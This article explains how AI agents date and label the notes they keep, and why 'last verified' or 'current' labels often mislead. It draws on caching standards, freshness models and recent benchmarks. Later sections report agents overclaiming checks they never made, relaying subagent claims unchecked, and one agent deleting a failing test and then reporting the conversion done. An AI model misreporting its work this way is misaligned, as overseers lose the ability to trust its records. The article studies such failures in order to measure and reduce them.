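# Freshness and provenance metadata in records written by AI agents

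## What agents write down and what the labels on it claim

Freshness and provenance metadata are short fields attached to stored information that show how recent it is and where it came from, such as the revision date on a map or the "last reviewed" line on a medical web page. AI agents now write these fields too. An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) that other software runs in a loop so that it can read files, run commands and act on the results. Agents keep notes as they work and head them with dates, source names and words like "verified" or "current", but they can write any of these labels without having checked anything.

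A *record* is any text an agent stores for later use, such as a memory entry, a status file, a project note, or a handoff document for whoever takes over. A *label* is a field on a record that describes the record itself, such as a date, a status, or a source.

### Why agents keep records, and who reads them

A model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next. It works from its context window, the limited amount of text it receives as input, and Anthropic notes in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that each session "begins with a fresh context window". Information from an earlier session survives only if it was saved to a file that a later session loads. Claude Code uses two sets of these files. People write standing instructions in CLAUDE.md files. The agent writes the other set, which Anthropic calls auto memory and which contains notes on the user's preferences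 and corrections, current decisions and deadlines, and where to find things outside the project. The first 200 lines of the memory index (or the first 25 kilobytes) load at the start of every conversation, so the model can still be reading a line from October in December, whether or not anyone has checked it since.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI for which agents wrote everything, including the documentation, about a million lines in five months. The repository holds plans with progress and decision logs, and an index of design documents that includes their verification status. Lopopolo says the team writes so much down because whatever the agent cannot reach in its context "effectively doesn't exist" for it. The team first tried one large instruction file, but it soon became "a graveyard of stale rules", and the agents could not tell which rules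 still held.

Lopopolo's graveyard is one example of a problem that *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes across the whole field. The survey covers 435 works on agents with lasting state and finds that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving that state than on governing it. An old summary can rank above new evidence because it matches the search better, and nothing marks it as expired.

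People also read these records, though not very closely. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents across several projects. Eleven said that as their instruction files grew, they rarely read them in full and could not confirm which rules the agent followed. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who run several agents at once and keep track of them with improvised methods, including plain text logs. They cite measurements showing that coding agents produce roughly 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an average adult reads about five. This gap helps explain why people skim. A reader who can't keep up probably uses the header to decide whether to read the rest.

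### How a date gets into a file

The *harness* is the ordinary software around a model. It sends the model its input, runs the operations the model requests and stores what comes back. A *tool call* is one of these requests, such as to read a file or run a test. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the exchange, in which "the model never runs anything on its own." The application first tells the model which operations exist and what inputs they take. The model responds with a structured request that names an operation and supplies the inputs. The application runs the operation and puts the result into the next message, and this repeats until the model responds without a tool call. The *transcript* is the harness's log of the whole session, including its messages, tool calls and results.

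When an agent saves a note, the model generates the text in a tool call and the harness writes it to a file without checking it against anything. The transcript therefore proves that the write took place, but not that the note is accurate. The model generates a label such as "Last verified: 28 November" in the same way as the rest of the note. If the agent actually reads a configuration file, the transcript also contains a separate entry for that read, with the file's contents as the result. Writing that the file was read does not create such an entry.

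A model has no clock, so it can misdate the documents it writes. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares two ways of getting the year out of a model: asking for it directly, and inferring it from the verb tense the model uses about dated events. The two rely on different internal mechanisms, and interventions that update the direct answer don't change the year implied by tense. On the forum of Cursor, an AI code editor, the user tdombui had already reported misdated documents in *Cursor AI is consistently dating documents with Dec 2024*, using a version built in late June 2025. In a similar thread, *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents*, one reply recommends having the model fetch the date from the terminal with a tool call, and mentions that one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not seem to have the problem.

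A better model or a harness that supplies today's date may well fix wrong dates of this sort, but neither corrects the label in front of the date. An agent that knows today is 28 November can still write "last verified 28 November" without having checked the record.

### A note about a billing service

Take an invented case. An agent maintains a project note for a team whose programs reach a billing service through a gateway, a server that passes requests between systems. According to the note, the billing service returns XML, a text format for structured data. Above that sentence stands a header:

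> Status: CURRENT. Last verified: 28 November. Source: gateway configuration

The transcripts and the configuration's change history show what actually happened. On 29 October the agent opened the gateway configuration, saw that the format was XML and recorded that in the note. On 15 November an engineer changed the configuration, and the service has returned JSON ever since. On 28 November the agent edited a heading in the note and updated its date. It has not opened the configuration since 29 October. Another agent that uses the note in December will write code to read XML, which the service no longer returns.

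*What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* describes a practitioner's return to a project after about a month. The project's notes listed fourteen repositories that still needed converting, a count that was right when it was written. A check of roughly two minutes showed that unrelated work had since emptied some of those repositories, and that people or agents had created others that weren't in the notes.

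### The claims inside a "last verified" line

A *check* compares a recorded claim with its source or with the world, in a way that could have found the claim false. Rereading a note for style, however carefully, does not check its content. Given this definition, the billing header contains six separate claims, and a reader who relies on it needs all of them.

| What the reader takes from the header | What happened | Where the evidence lies |
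|---|---|---|
| A check took place | The agent edited a heading | The tool calls in the transcript |
| It covered this claim, about this service | The agent touched only the note | The file or service each call addressed |
| It took place on 28 November | The agent last read the configuration on 29 October | The times of the calls |
| Whoever made it was able to judge | The agent could have read the setting but did not look | The checker's access, and what the method can detect |
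| The result was positive | There was no result; a look would have shown JSON | The output of the call |
| Nothing has changed since | The configuration had changed 13 days before the stated date | The configuration as it stands now |

The billing case is slightly unusual because every row fails. More often, some claims hold and others do not. The practitioner with the fourteen repositories had also asked an agent to move a folder of bookmarks into a single table, and the agent deleted 474 files in the process. The practitioner counted the deletions, opened four files the agent had kept, and compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes. Everything matched. Later that night, a separately written extraction found 196 missing links. The first conversion had taken only one link from each note, and all the sampled rows came from notes with only one link. A "verified" label on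 that table would have been accurate about the act, the date and the result but misleading about coverage, because the check could not have found this fault.

The confirmer's ability to judge a claim gets the least attention in practice. The developer Patdolitse, who opened the forum thread *How do you stop an AI's guess from quietly becoming "fact"*, separates a passing test from a person's approval, and both from the agent's own reasoning, which stays a guess "until something real touches it". The label "confirmed" could mean any of the three. Another participant doubted that human approval deserves much weight, since people who have to tag every entry by hand will end up approving everything.

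None of the six claims follows from the header's text. The agent wrote the line after editing a heading, but it would have written the same line if it had opened the configuration on 28 November and found XML, so a reader can't tell from the line which happened. The claim that nothing has changed since is even harder to support, because a careful check on 28 November doesn't guarantee anything about the 29th. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies this problem with an experiment in which an agent inherits a one-line memory derived from an archived record of day 31. A newer record replaces the archived one on day 68 in one version of the experiment but not in the other. The memory is the same in both versions, so the agent can discover the replacement only by using one of a limited number of requests to look it up.

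A header that establishes nothing can still be evidence. How strong it is depends on how much likelier the agent is to write the line after a check than without one:

odds of a check, given the header = odds before reading it × P(header | check) ÷ P(header | no check)

Suppose an agent writes the line in 95% of the sessions in which it checks and in 60% of those in which it only edits (these figures are made up). The ratio of the two rates is about 1.6, so a reader who started at even odds should put the chance of a check at 61% after seeing the line. If the agent renews the date at every edit, as the one in the billing case seems to, the ratio falls towards 1 and the line carries almost no information about checking. The true rates have to be measured, and they differ between agents and between kinds of work.

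The transcript is a much better record than the header of what the agent did, since it shows which calls the agent made, when, on what, and what came back. But it doesn't establish the current state of the systems the agent worked on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", though the customer has a flight only if the airline's database contains a reservation. Similarly, a transcript can show that nobody read the gateway configuration on 28 November, but finding out what the service returns today requires checking the configuration. Transcripts also tend to disappear before notes do. Anthropic explains that Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set retention period but exempts the memory files, so a note can outlast the evidence that its header is wrong.

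### Time, status and source

Leaving the labels off would not help. Patdolitse started the forum thread after finding things an agent had made up stored alongside facts a person had confirmed, "Same shape, same weight", with new sessions building on both. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) uses an unlabelled store as its experimental baseline, in which an entry that merges several older ones looks just like a fresh note. In its comparison condition, the runtime (the harness) labels every entry, and the model only proposes what to store. Labels describe different things, though, and the billing header contains one of each main kind.

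"28 November" is a time label, but a bare date leaves open which event it dates: the writing of the record (its write time), the last check of the claim (its check time), or something in the world. Even a date that software supplies can be unclear in this way. When Claude writes a memory file that begins with a block of metadata fields, Claude Code records the write time in a field named "modified". This timestamp shows when someone last wrote the file, though Anthropic tells users that it "shows how current the fact is". On the billing note, such a field would correctly give 28 November, but the service would still be returning JSON.

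"CURRENT" is a status label, as are "verified", "done" and "confirmed". A status label gives a conclusion without showing who reached it, how or when. It also stays the same until somebody changes it. In the billing case, the only event that should have prompted a change was the engineer's edit of 15 November, which was in a different file.

The source label, "Gateway configuration", is the only true part of the header, since the sentence about XML did come from there. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* treats the link from a memory to its source as a historical fact that never changes. A memory goes stale when the current record withdraws its claim, but the link stays correct, so an accurate source label doesn't show that the claim is current. The label is also the only part of the header that the reader can act on, by opening the gateway configuration and checking. It would be more useful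 if it identified the version the agent read. For this purpose, one participant in the forum thread has begun adding commit identifiers to changelogs. These are the codes that the version-control system Git assigns to each saved change. If the header included the identifier of the October version, a reader could see in one query that the configuration had changed since. The reader would then have to look at the change itself to see whether it affected the billing format.

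## Freshness: when a fact was last known to hold

The only date in the billing note's header is 28 November, when the agent edited a heading. A reader who wants to know whether the service still returns XML needs other dates, particularly the date when this was last known to be true. From that date, the reader can estimate how likely it is to still be true.

### Three times for one sentence

A recorded claim has a write time, a check time and a *valid time*, which is the period during which it is true. For the sentence about XML, the write time is 28 November, the check time is 29 October, and the valid time ended on 15 November, when the engineer changed the configuration. A claim is *fresh* while it matches the current state of what it describes and *stale* once it does not, so this one went stale on 15 November, regardless of later changes to the file.

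Database designers have long distinguished two of these times. Suppose a clerk learns in March that an employee moved house in January. The new address has a valid time that starts in January and a *transaction time* (the database term for write time) that starts in March. A database that stores both, known as bitemporal, can show where the employee lived in February and which address the office had on file then. Software can set the transaction time automatically when it writes a record, but valid time has to come from someone who knows what happened. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), for instance, takes valid times from the public database Wikidata, whose editors record facts such as the years in which a cyclist rode for a team.

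Neither of these times records when a fact was last checked. If the clerk phones the employee in June and confirms the address, the table doesn't need to change, because it already lists that address with an open valid time. The table can therefore be correct without showing whether anyone has checked the address since March.

A file's modification date is a transaction time for the whole file, so editing one heading also renews the date for every sentence below it. If an agent opens the gateway configuration and finds the expected format, the claim in the note has a newer check time, but the note's modification date doesn't change. The "modified" field that Claude Code adds to memory files has both problems.

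Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, document the first fault in real projects. They searched GitHub for active repositories whose instruction files for agents still gave the old location of something developers had moved, and studied three of them closely. The instruction file for pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, gives a command for running a group of tests. Developers moved those tests on 14 July 2026 and then edited the instruction file twice without changing the command. The equivalent line stayed unchanged through 13 later edits in a second project, cog, and through four in the third, aghub. Anyone who dated these lines by the file's last edit would have thought them newer than the change that broke them. Three cases can't show how common this is, but they also cite a survey by Treude and Baltes, which flagged possibly outdated references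 to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories.

### Confirming a copy and merely keeping it

Web software has a well-tested way of handling check times. Browsers and other programs keep copies of web pages in a local store, called a *cache*, to avoid fetching the same page repeatedly. *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), a June 2022 internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets out when a cache may reuse a copy without contacting the server it came from.

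Under this rule, a copy counts as fresh as long as its *freshness lifetime* is greater than its age. The freshness lifetime is how long the cache may use the copy without a new check, and the server usually states it, for example as 3,600 seconds. The age is the time since the server generated the copy or last confirmed it. This is a weaker sense of "fresh" than the one defined above. The page on the server could change a minute after the cache stores it, and the copy would still count as fresh for the rest of the hour. The lifetime is the server operator's forecast of how long the page will stay the same.

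When the lifetime runs out, the cache normally *revalidates* the copy by sending the server a request that includes an identifier of the version it holds. If that version is still current, the server sends a short reply with the code 304, "Not Modified", and the cache can keep using the copy, whose age now counts from this confirmation. If the page has changed, the server sends the new page instead. If the server fails with an error, the cache may in some circumstances use the old copy, but the copy keeps aging, since only a successful validation resets its age. Similarly, an agent that gets a permission error when it tries to open the gateway configuration has no grounds for recording a new "last verified" date.

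Storing, using or passing on a copy does not reset its age. Caches often fetch from other caches, and the age that Fielding and colleagues define adds up the time a response has spent in each of them, so a page that sat in one cache for six days is six days old when it enters the next. Agents' notes usually have no such rule. If the agent copies the sentence about XML into a handoff document on 28 November, the new file gets a new date and the sentence looks new, though nobody has checked it for 30 days.

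Two smaller rules in the standard are also relevant to agents. A cache without a clock must revalidate a copy every time it uses it, which would be a demanding rule for a model that knows the date only from its notes. When a server states no lifetime, a cache may estimate one from when the page last changed. A typical estimate is 10% of the time since then, so a page that has not changed for 100 days gets a lifetime of ten days. This is a reasonable use of a modification date, but the date is when the source changed, not the copy. For the billing note, the useful fact on 28 November would have been that the gateway configuration had changed 13 days earlier.

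In *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) call expiry times the de facto mechanism for keeping cached data reasonably fresh, but consider them impractical for applications that need very recent data. Choosing a sensible expiry time requires some idea of how fast a copy goes out of date.

### The chance that a fact still holds

Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, worked this out for search engines, which store copies of millions of pages and have to decide when to revisit them. They define the *freshness* of a stored item as 1 if it matches its source and 0 if it doesn't, and the freshness of a whole store as the fraction of its items that match. Their *age*, unlike the caching standard's, is zero while the copy matches its source, and after that it is the time since the source changed.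 On 28 November the billing claim had an age of 13 days by their definition and 30 days by the caching standard's, though its file was brand new. A cache can compute the standard's age from its own log. Cho and Garcia-Molina's age depends on when the source changed, so a reader who hasn't looked at the source has to estimate it from a model of how changes arrive.

The model is a Poisson process: changes come at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate of *r* per day. Divide the *t* days since the last check into *n* short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about *rt/n*, so the chance that no slice contains a change is (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

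P(the fact still holds *t* days after a check) = exp(−*rt*)

Now suppose someone checks the fact every *I* days and corrects the record if necessary. Just after each check the chance is 1, and it then falls along this curve until the next one. Its average over the interval is the area under the curve divided by the length of the interval:

average freshness = (1/*I*) ∫₀ᴵ exp(−*rt*) d*t* = (1 − exp(−*rI*)) / (*rI*)

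Take a fact that changes every ten days on average, so that *r* is 0.1 per day.

| Days | Chance that the fact still holds this long after a check | Average freshness with checks this far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

A week after a check, the fact is about as likely to be wrong as right. Weekly checks give an average freshness of 0.72, because the average includes the first days after each check, when the fact probably still holds. To keep the average at 0.8, someone would have to check about every four and a half days.

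Using the same numbers, suppose the agent last checked the fact 30 days ago but renewed the date yesterday while editing something else. A reader who takes the new date for a check date will put the chance that the fact still holds at 0.90, when it is actually 0.05. The correct date would have given the reader good reason to check the source.

These averages also assume regular checks. Cho and Garcia-Molina show that if checks come at random moments, average freshness drops to 1/(1 + *rI*), where *I* is now the average gap between checks. For one check a week on average, that is 0.59 instead of 0.72. Agents that check a fact only when a task involves it are probably closer to the lower figure.

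Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the model by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes followed the predicted exponential curve closely. But daily visits could not catch faster changes, and four months was too short to learn much about pages that rarely change. Cho and Garcia-Molina also note that pages updated on a schedule may not fit the model. A team's configuration files are very different from popular web pages in 1999, so someone would have to estimate *r* for them separately. If the source is under version control, its history gives a starting estimate, but probably one that is too high, since most edits to a configuration file won't affect the one setting that a note describes.

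### One age, many rates

Even where the model fits each fact, age is a poor guide to a whole set of notes if the facts change at different rates. Suppose half of a project's facts change at a rate of 0.01 per day and half at 0.19, so that the average is still 0.1. Thirty days after a check, 74% of the slow facts still hold, but only 0.3% of the fast ones. Overall, 37% still hold, whereas applying the formula to the average rate would give 5%. "Last verified 30 days ago" is decent evidence that a note about the project's programming language is still correct, but it is nearly worthless for a list of open bugs.

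Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that checking each item in proportion to how often it changes always gives a lower average freshness than checking all items equally often. In one of their examples, five items change once, twice, three, four and five times a day, and only five checks a day are possible in total. The best plan checks each of the first four items between 1.14 and 1.36 times a day and never checks the fifth, because the result of a check on something that changes five times a day stays accurate for only a few hours. This seems to favor leaving such facts out of an agent's notes and having the reader look them up when needed. The calculation gives every item equal weight, though, so a fast-changing fact that determines where a payment goes should still be checked, whatever the effect on average freshness.

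The bigger problem for age as a predictor is that records don't go stale independently. Among 20 notes on unrelated things, each with an even chance of still holding a week after its check, about ten will be stale by then, and the chance that all of them are is around one in a million. If all 20 depend on the same gateway configuration, there is an even chance that the whole set is stale. Average freshness is the same in both cases, but when the notes share a source, finding one wrong puts the other 19 in doubt, even those with recent and accurate dates. The reader then needs to know whether something has happened that affects the claim, and several recent benchmarks test whether models can work this out.

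### Changes that someone mentions in passing

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a later remark makes an old memory wrong without openly contradicting it. For example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions having broken a leg. The user never says that their commute has changed, but an assistant that keeps recommending bicycle routes has failed to infer that they probably can't cycle for now.

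The benchmark has 400 such expert-reviewed scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics. Each scenario places an old remark and a new one in a conversation history of up to about 150,000 tokens, among sessions on other subjects. In half of the design, the conflict is direct because both remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the conflict is propagated. The new remark changes one thing, and as a result the old memory about something else no longer holds, as with the leg and the commute. Propagated conflicts correspond to the 20 notes that depend on one configuration.

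Each scenario comes with three queries, 1,200 in all. The first asks whether the old belief still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day, and the model has to object. The third is an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for the week, that mentions neither remark. The model can answer it well only by applying the new one. A second model grades the responses, and its grades agreed with human ones in 95.8% of cases.

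| System | Direct: asked outright | Direct: false premise | Direct: ordinary request | Propagated: asked outright | Propagated: false premise | Propagated: ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
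| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% | 78% | 32% | 89% | 75% | 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini-3.1-pro was the best model tested, at 55.2%. It nearly always recognised a direct conflict when asked about it, but in 70% of the same scenarios it went along with a question that assumed the old state. This matters for handoffs because task descriptions often contain old assumptions. If the billing service has changed its format, an agent whose instructions begin "since the billing service returns XML" is given a false premise without being asked whether the format has changed.

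Chao and colleagues traced the failures in more detail in LightMem, an existing memory system. When a new remark arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old memory among its top three results 60.5% of the time, but the system flagged only 3.3% of these old memories as needing an update, leaving both versions in the store. When a new remark arrives in their own prototype, CUPMem, the system searches for older memories that the remark might affect, including indirectly, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the biggest gains on queries that were explicitly about the old belief or phrased as if it were still true. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem still did worse than Gemini-3.1-pro without a memory system.

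Leaving both versions of a fact in the store can lead a model to answer with the obsolete one, even when the model is told which is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by giving two models four short numbered statements and a question. The prompt explained that higher numbers were newer and replaced lower ones. In one condition, the model saw the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly without the obsolete version. With it, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in all 50 errors the model chose the old value.

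The size of the effect is uncertain because the "newer" facts were invented and the obsolete ones were often true. For example, one statement named Thomas Kyd instead of Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a model may answer "Beaumarchais" because it learned the name in training. Still, the models were given the current fact and a rule for choosing it, and the weaker model failed more than half the time.

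Software could instead sort the versions by date before the model sees them. Murshed tests this on 892 real facts that changed at least once between 2010 and 2020, and reports results for a little over half of them. A search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated version first for 53% of queries. This is about what one would expect, since "plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about a cyclist's current team equally well. Putting the more recent of the top two results first raised the share of queries with a current version at the top from 46% to 92.5%. The old version usually remained further down the list, where it could still mislead a model.

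Murshed notes that this repair assumes trustworthy timestamps, which is a large assumption for agent notes. If another agent had written a correct note about JSON on 16 November, sorting by date would place it below the XML note, whose header is dated 28 November.

Most of these models are no longer recent, and newer ones may well score much higher on the same tests. The best models Chao and colleagues tested came out in early 2026. Greater size alone may not be enough. *STALE*'s larger Qwen model did much better than the smaller one, but *The Memory Trust Gap*, a follow-up from September 2026, reports that the effect of stale evidence changes direction with model size.

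### Following a change to the records that depend on it

Propagated conflicts are hard partly because the model has to infer from general knowledge which memories depend on which. If a system stored those links instead, software could follow them when a fact changed and mark every memory that depended on it. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when a reason no longer held.

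Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply it to agent memory. Their system keeps memories in a graph with two kinds of links. One connects a memory to another that it supports, and the other connects a memory to a later decision that used it. When new evidence arrives, a language model selects which existing memories the evidence directly replaces, and ordinary software then follows the links from those memories. In their hotel booking example, news that Hotel X is sold out on 10 January replaces a stored memory, which becomes "superseded". A claim that this memory supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". A memory that resembles the replaced one but doesn't depend on it stays active.

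The test used 100 invented cases in five areas, including personal preferences, projects and the state of software tools. Each case had six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions: one about the current state, one with a stale premise, and one about the past. *PACMI* made 3 errors in 300 answers, against 29 for the best alternative, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

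The links contributed little to this gain that the test could detect. Without the step that follows them, errors rose from 3 to 11, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Most of the gain came from a separate component that compares each question with the superseded memories and warns the model about a stale premise. Without that component, errors on the 100 stale-premise questions rose from 3 to 50. Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the links made little difference because each case had only six old memories and the model's input had room for five entries, so the model nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. Links should matter more in a store with thousands of notes, where the new evidence may never reach the model, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

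People had also drawn the links by hand, so *PACMI* started with information that the other systems lacked. Wang and colleagues leave finding links in raw text to later work. In project notes, source labels could supply some of these links. If 20 notes name the gateway configuration as their source, a program can find all 20 when that file changes. It will miss any note whose author left the source out or named the wrong one.

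In one comparison, a system that rewrote old memories in place, as agents do when they update a status file, correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, while *PACMI*, which keeps the old text and marks it, answered all of them correctly. Similarly, if the agent replaces "XML" with "JSON" in the billing note and keeps nothing else, a later reader puzzled by code written in early November can't learn from the note that XML was once right.

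### Changes that nobody announces

In all of these tests, the system receives the new information, either because the user mentions the broken leg or because the researchers supply a statement that the hotel is full. Facts about a project mostly change without the system being told. The caching standard has a similar limit. A cache must discard or recheck its copy of a page when a successful request to change that page passes through it, but changes made by another route don't trigger this. The engineer who edited the gateway configuration on 15 November sent nothing through the agent's memory, so neither CUPMem nor *PACMI* would have had anything to react to.

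*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation. An agent works with simulated apps for payments, messages, contacts and music, and repeats each task six times, keeping its notes between rounds. In one version of each task, the data stay the same. In the other, the researchers alter the database after the third round so that the right answer changes, and don't tell the agent. With Qwen3.8-27B and an ordinary searchable memory, the agent succeeded in 83.4% of the last three rounds when the data stayed the same and in 18.4% when they changed. The same model with no memory succeeded in 68.9% after the change.

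The notes clearly helped while the facts stayed the same, but were much worse than having no notes once the facts changed. In all 1,260 later rounds where the agent's stored answer to a question was out of date, it gave the old answer. On tasks that called for an action, it acted on the wrong target in 16.8% of the rounds after the change, for example by sending money to a contact who no longer had the phone number in question. Ren and Zhang always changed the exact fact that mattered, so these figures show what happens once a note is stale but don't measure how often notes go stale.

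The conversational tests also leave out actions. As Ding and colleagues point out, *STALE* tests whether an agent knows that a value is stale, not whether it holds back a tool call that depends on the value. Every scenario in *STALE* also contains a memory that is no longer true, so its scores don't show how often a system would discard notes that are still correct. Such mistakes matter in a project where most notes are fine.

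An agent can usually check project records against the project itself, unlike a user's remarks about cycling. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested whether newer models do this by having Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix 22 bugs in the three projects with outdated instruction files. Each model worked with the stale line, with a corrected one and with the line removed, for 732 runs in total. The agents usually followed the stale line when the task led them to it. They used the old path in 78 of 80 runs where the line gave a test command and in 55 of 80 where it described a procedure, but in none of 84 where it gave a location that the task didn't require.

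The harm was modest, since the agents fixed the bug in nearly every run. The clearest effect was that Sonnet made about two extra tool calls per run when given the stale test command. But in 19 of its 40 runs with that command, the first test command Sonnet ran after fixing the bug ran no tests, because the folder no longer existed, and the tool still reported success. Such a call looks like a check in the transcript but could not have found a problem. Sonnet then needed further calls to test its fix properly.

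Agents ran into an outdated path in an instruction file in 133 runs and found the right location in 130 of them. In doing so, they checked the instruction directly against the project and saw that it was wrong. They mentioned the mismatch in their final report in only 21 of the 133 runs, and none of them corrected the instruction file. Nobody had asked them to, since their task was to fix a bug, but the next agent to open the project would start with the same outdated path.

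## What "verified" means and how often it is false

In the last of those experiments, agents checked an instruction, found it wrong and recorded nothing. Agents also record checks they never made. Counting these cases first requires defining what makes a label true.

The label "verified" on a claim is true if it meets four conditions:

1. A check took place.
2. The check covered the object that the label names.
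3. The check could have found the claim false.
4. The check succeeded, meaning that its result agreed with the claim.

These are four of the six claims in the billing header. The other two, the date of the check and the absence of changes since, concern freshness, and a claim can go stale without making the label false. *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026), an account of running several coding agents for five months, describes a code change that passed a security audit at 03:13 and failed it at 03:20 because someone had published a new security warning in between, though the record of the 03:13 result was still true.

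Researchers use similar criteria to decide what counts as verification. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts an action only if the agent takes it after producing the work and gets outside evidence on whether the work meets a requirement. Running a test or opening a finished file to look for an expected property qualifies, but writing that the result "looks correct" does not. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) warns its reviewing agent against a *proxy*, a weaker check that a wrong answer would also pass, such as seeing that a program ran. Searching the gateway configuration for the word "billing" would be a proxy because the search succeeds whether the format is XML or JSON.

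### Hard cases

When an agent reads only part of a file, whether a "verified" label is true depends on what the label covers. If the agent read the line that sets the billing format, "format verified" is true even if it skipped a thousand other lines, but "configuration reviewed" is false. The unread part may also contain the result. Two of Holloran's agents made the same change to a project and reported that the tests passed, but both changes failed the project's automatic tests within minutes. When Holloran asked one of the agents how it had verified the tests, it answered that it had read only the end of the output.

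An agent may also run the tests, see them pass and then edit the code again. The tests covered an earlier version, so a "verified" label on the delivered code is false, even if the last edit was harmless. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies this rule to a field that coding agents set to "verified=true". It counts the field as supported only if a relevant check followed the last change to the source code, whether or not the finished code is correct.

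In other cases, the recorded action took place but failed. Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, describes a website feature that notifies search engines when a page changes. It reported the number of pages it had tried to submit as the number submitted, even though the receiving service was rejecting all of them. An ordinary program produced this count, so a label can be wrong even when software wrote it.

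An agent may also write "verified" because a *subagent*, a second agent it started to do part of the work, reported success. The label is then true only if the subagent's check was sound, which the main agent can't tell from the report alone. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". By contrast, one agent in the paper's experiments had a subagent search part of a codebase for problems, then reported that it had confirmed the main findings itself before including them.

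Finally, a claim can be correct even though nobody checked it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, describes an agent that repaired a missing link on a user's dashboard. The agent listed the link's presence in the sidebar under "Verified working", but it had never seen the sidebar, because the page required a login and the agent's request had only returned a redirect. The link may well have been there, since the agent had written the code for it and the new version had gone live. Transluce counts the statement as misleading, but as a borderline case rather than a severe one.

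### False labels, false claims and lies

The dashboard case shows that a label can be false while the claim under it is true. For the sentence about XML, there are four combinations:

| | The service returns XML | The service returns JSON |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a sound check and found XML | True label, true claim | True label, false claim: the format changed later, or the check missed something |
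| The agent only edited a heading | False label, true claim | False label, false claim |

Someone who checks whether the notes are true will find the false claims, but not the true claims that an agent labeled "verified" without checking. Those false labels do no immediate harm, but they make the labels look more reliable than they are. If an agent writes "verified" on everything and most facts in the project rarely change, nearly all the claims it labels will be true. A reader who learns to trust the labels will be misled when a fact does change.

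A false label about an agent's own work is an *overclaim*, meaning that the agent reports work its transcript shows it did not do. Smyth and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination, which researchers judge against the model's input or general knowledge. For example, an agent hallucinates if it invents a billing format and overclaims if it reports reading a configuration it never opened. The tool calls and results that contradict an overclaim are already in the agent's context.

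A lie also requires that the speaker believes the statement is false and wants someone to accept it. Transcripts rarely provide conclusive evidence of this, though some come close. In another of Transluce's cases, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests. Holloran attributes the false reports in those five months to "lossy summaries", not deception. The four conditions don't include intent, so a reader can apply them without deciding whether the agent lied.

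### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, to measure how often agents misreport the extent of their work. In each of its five tasks, an agent must write a one-page brief based on a large set of files. The researchers planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would report them.

| Task | Material | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Code of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
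| Infrastructure review | Configuration of cloud systems | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | Code of a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | Mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning | A software team's list of pending work | 519 | 3 |

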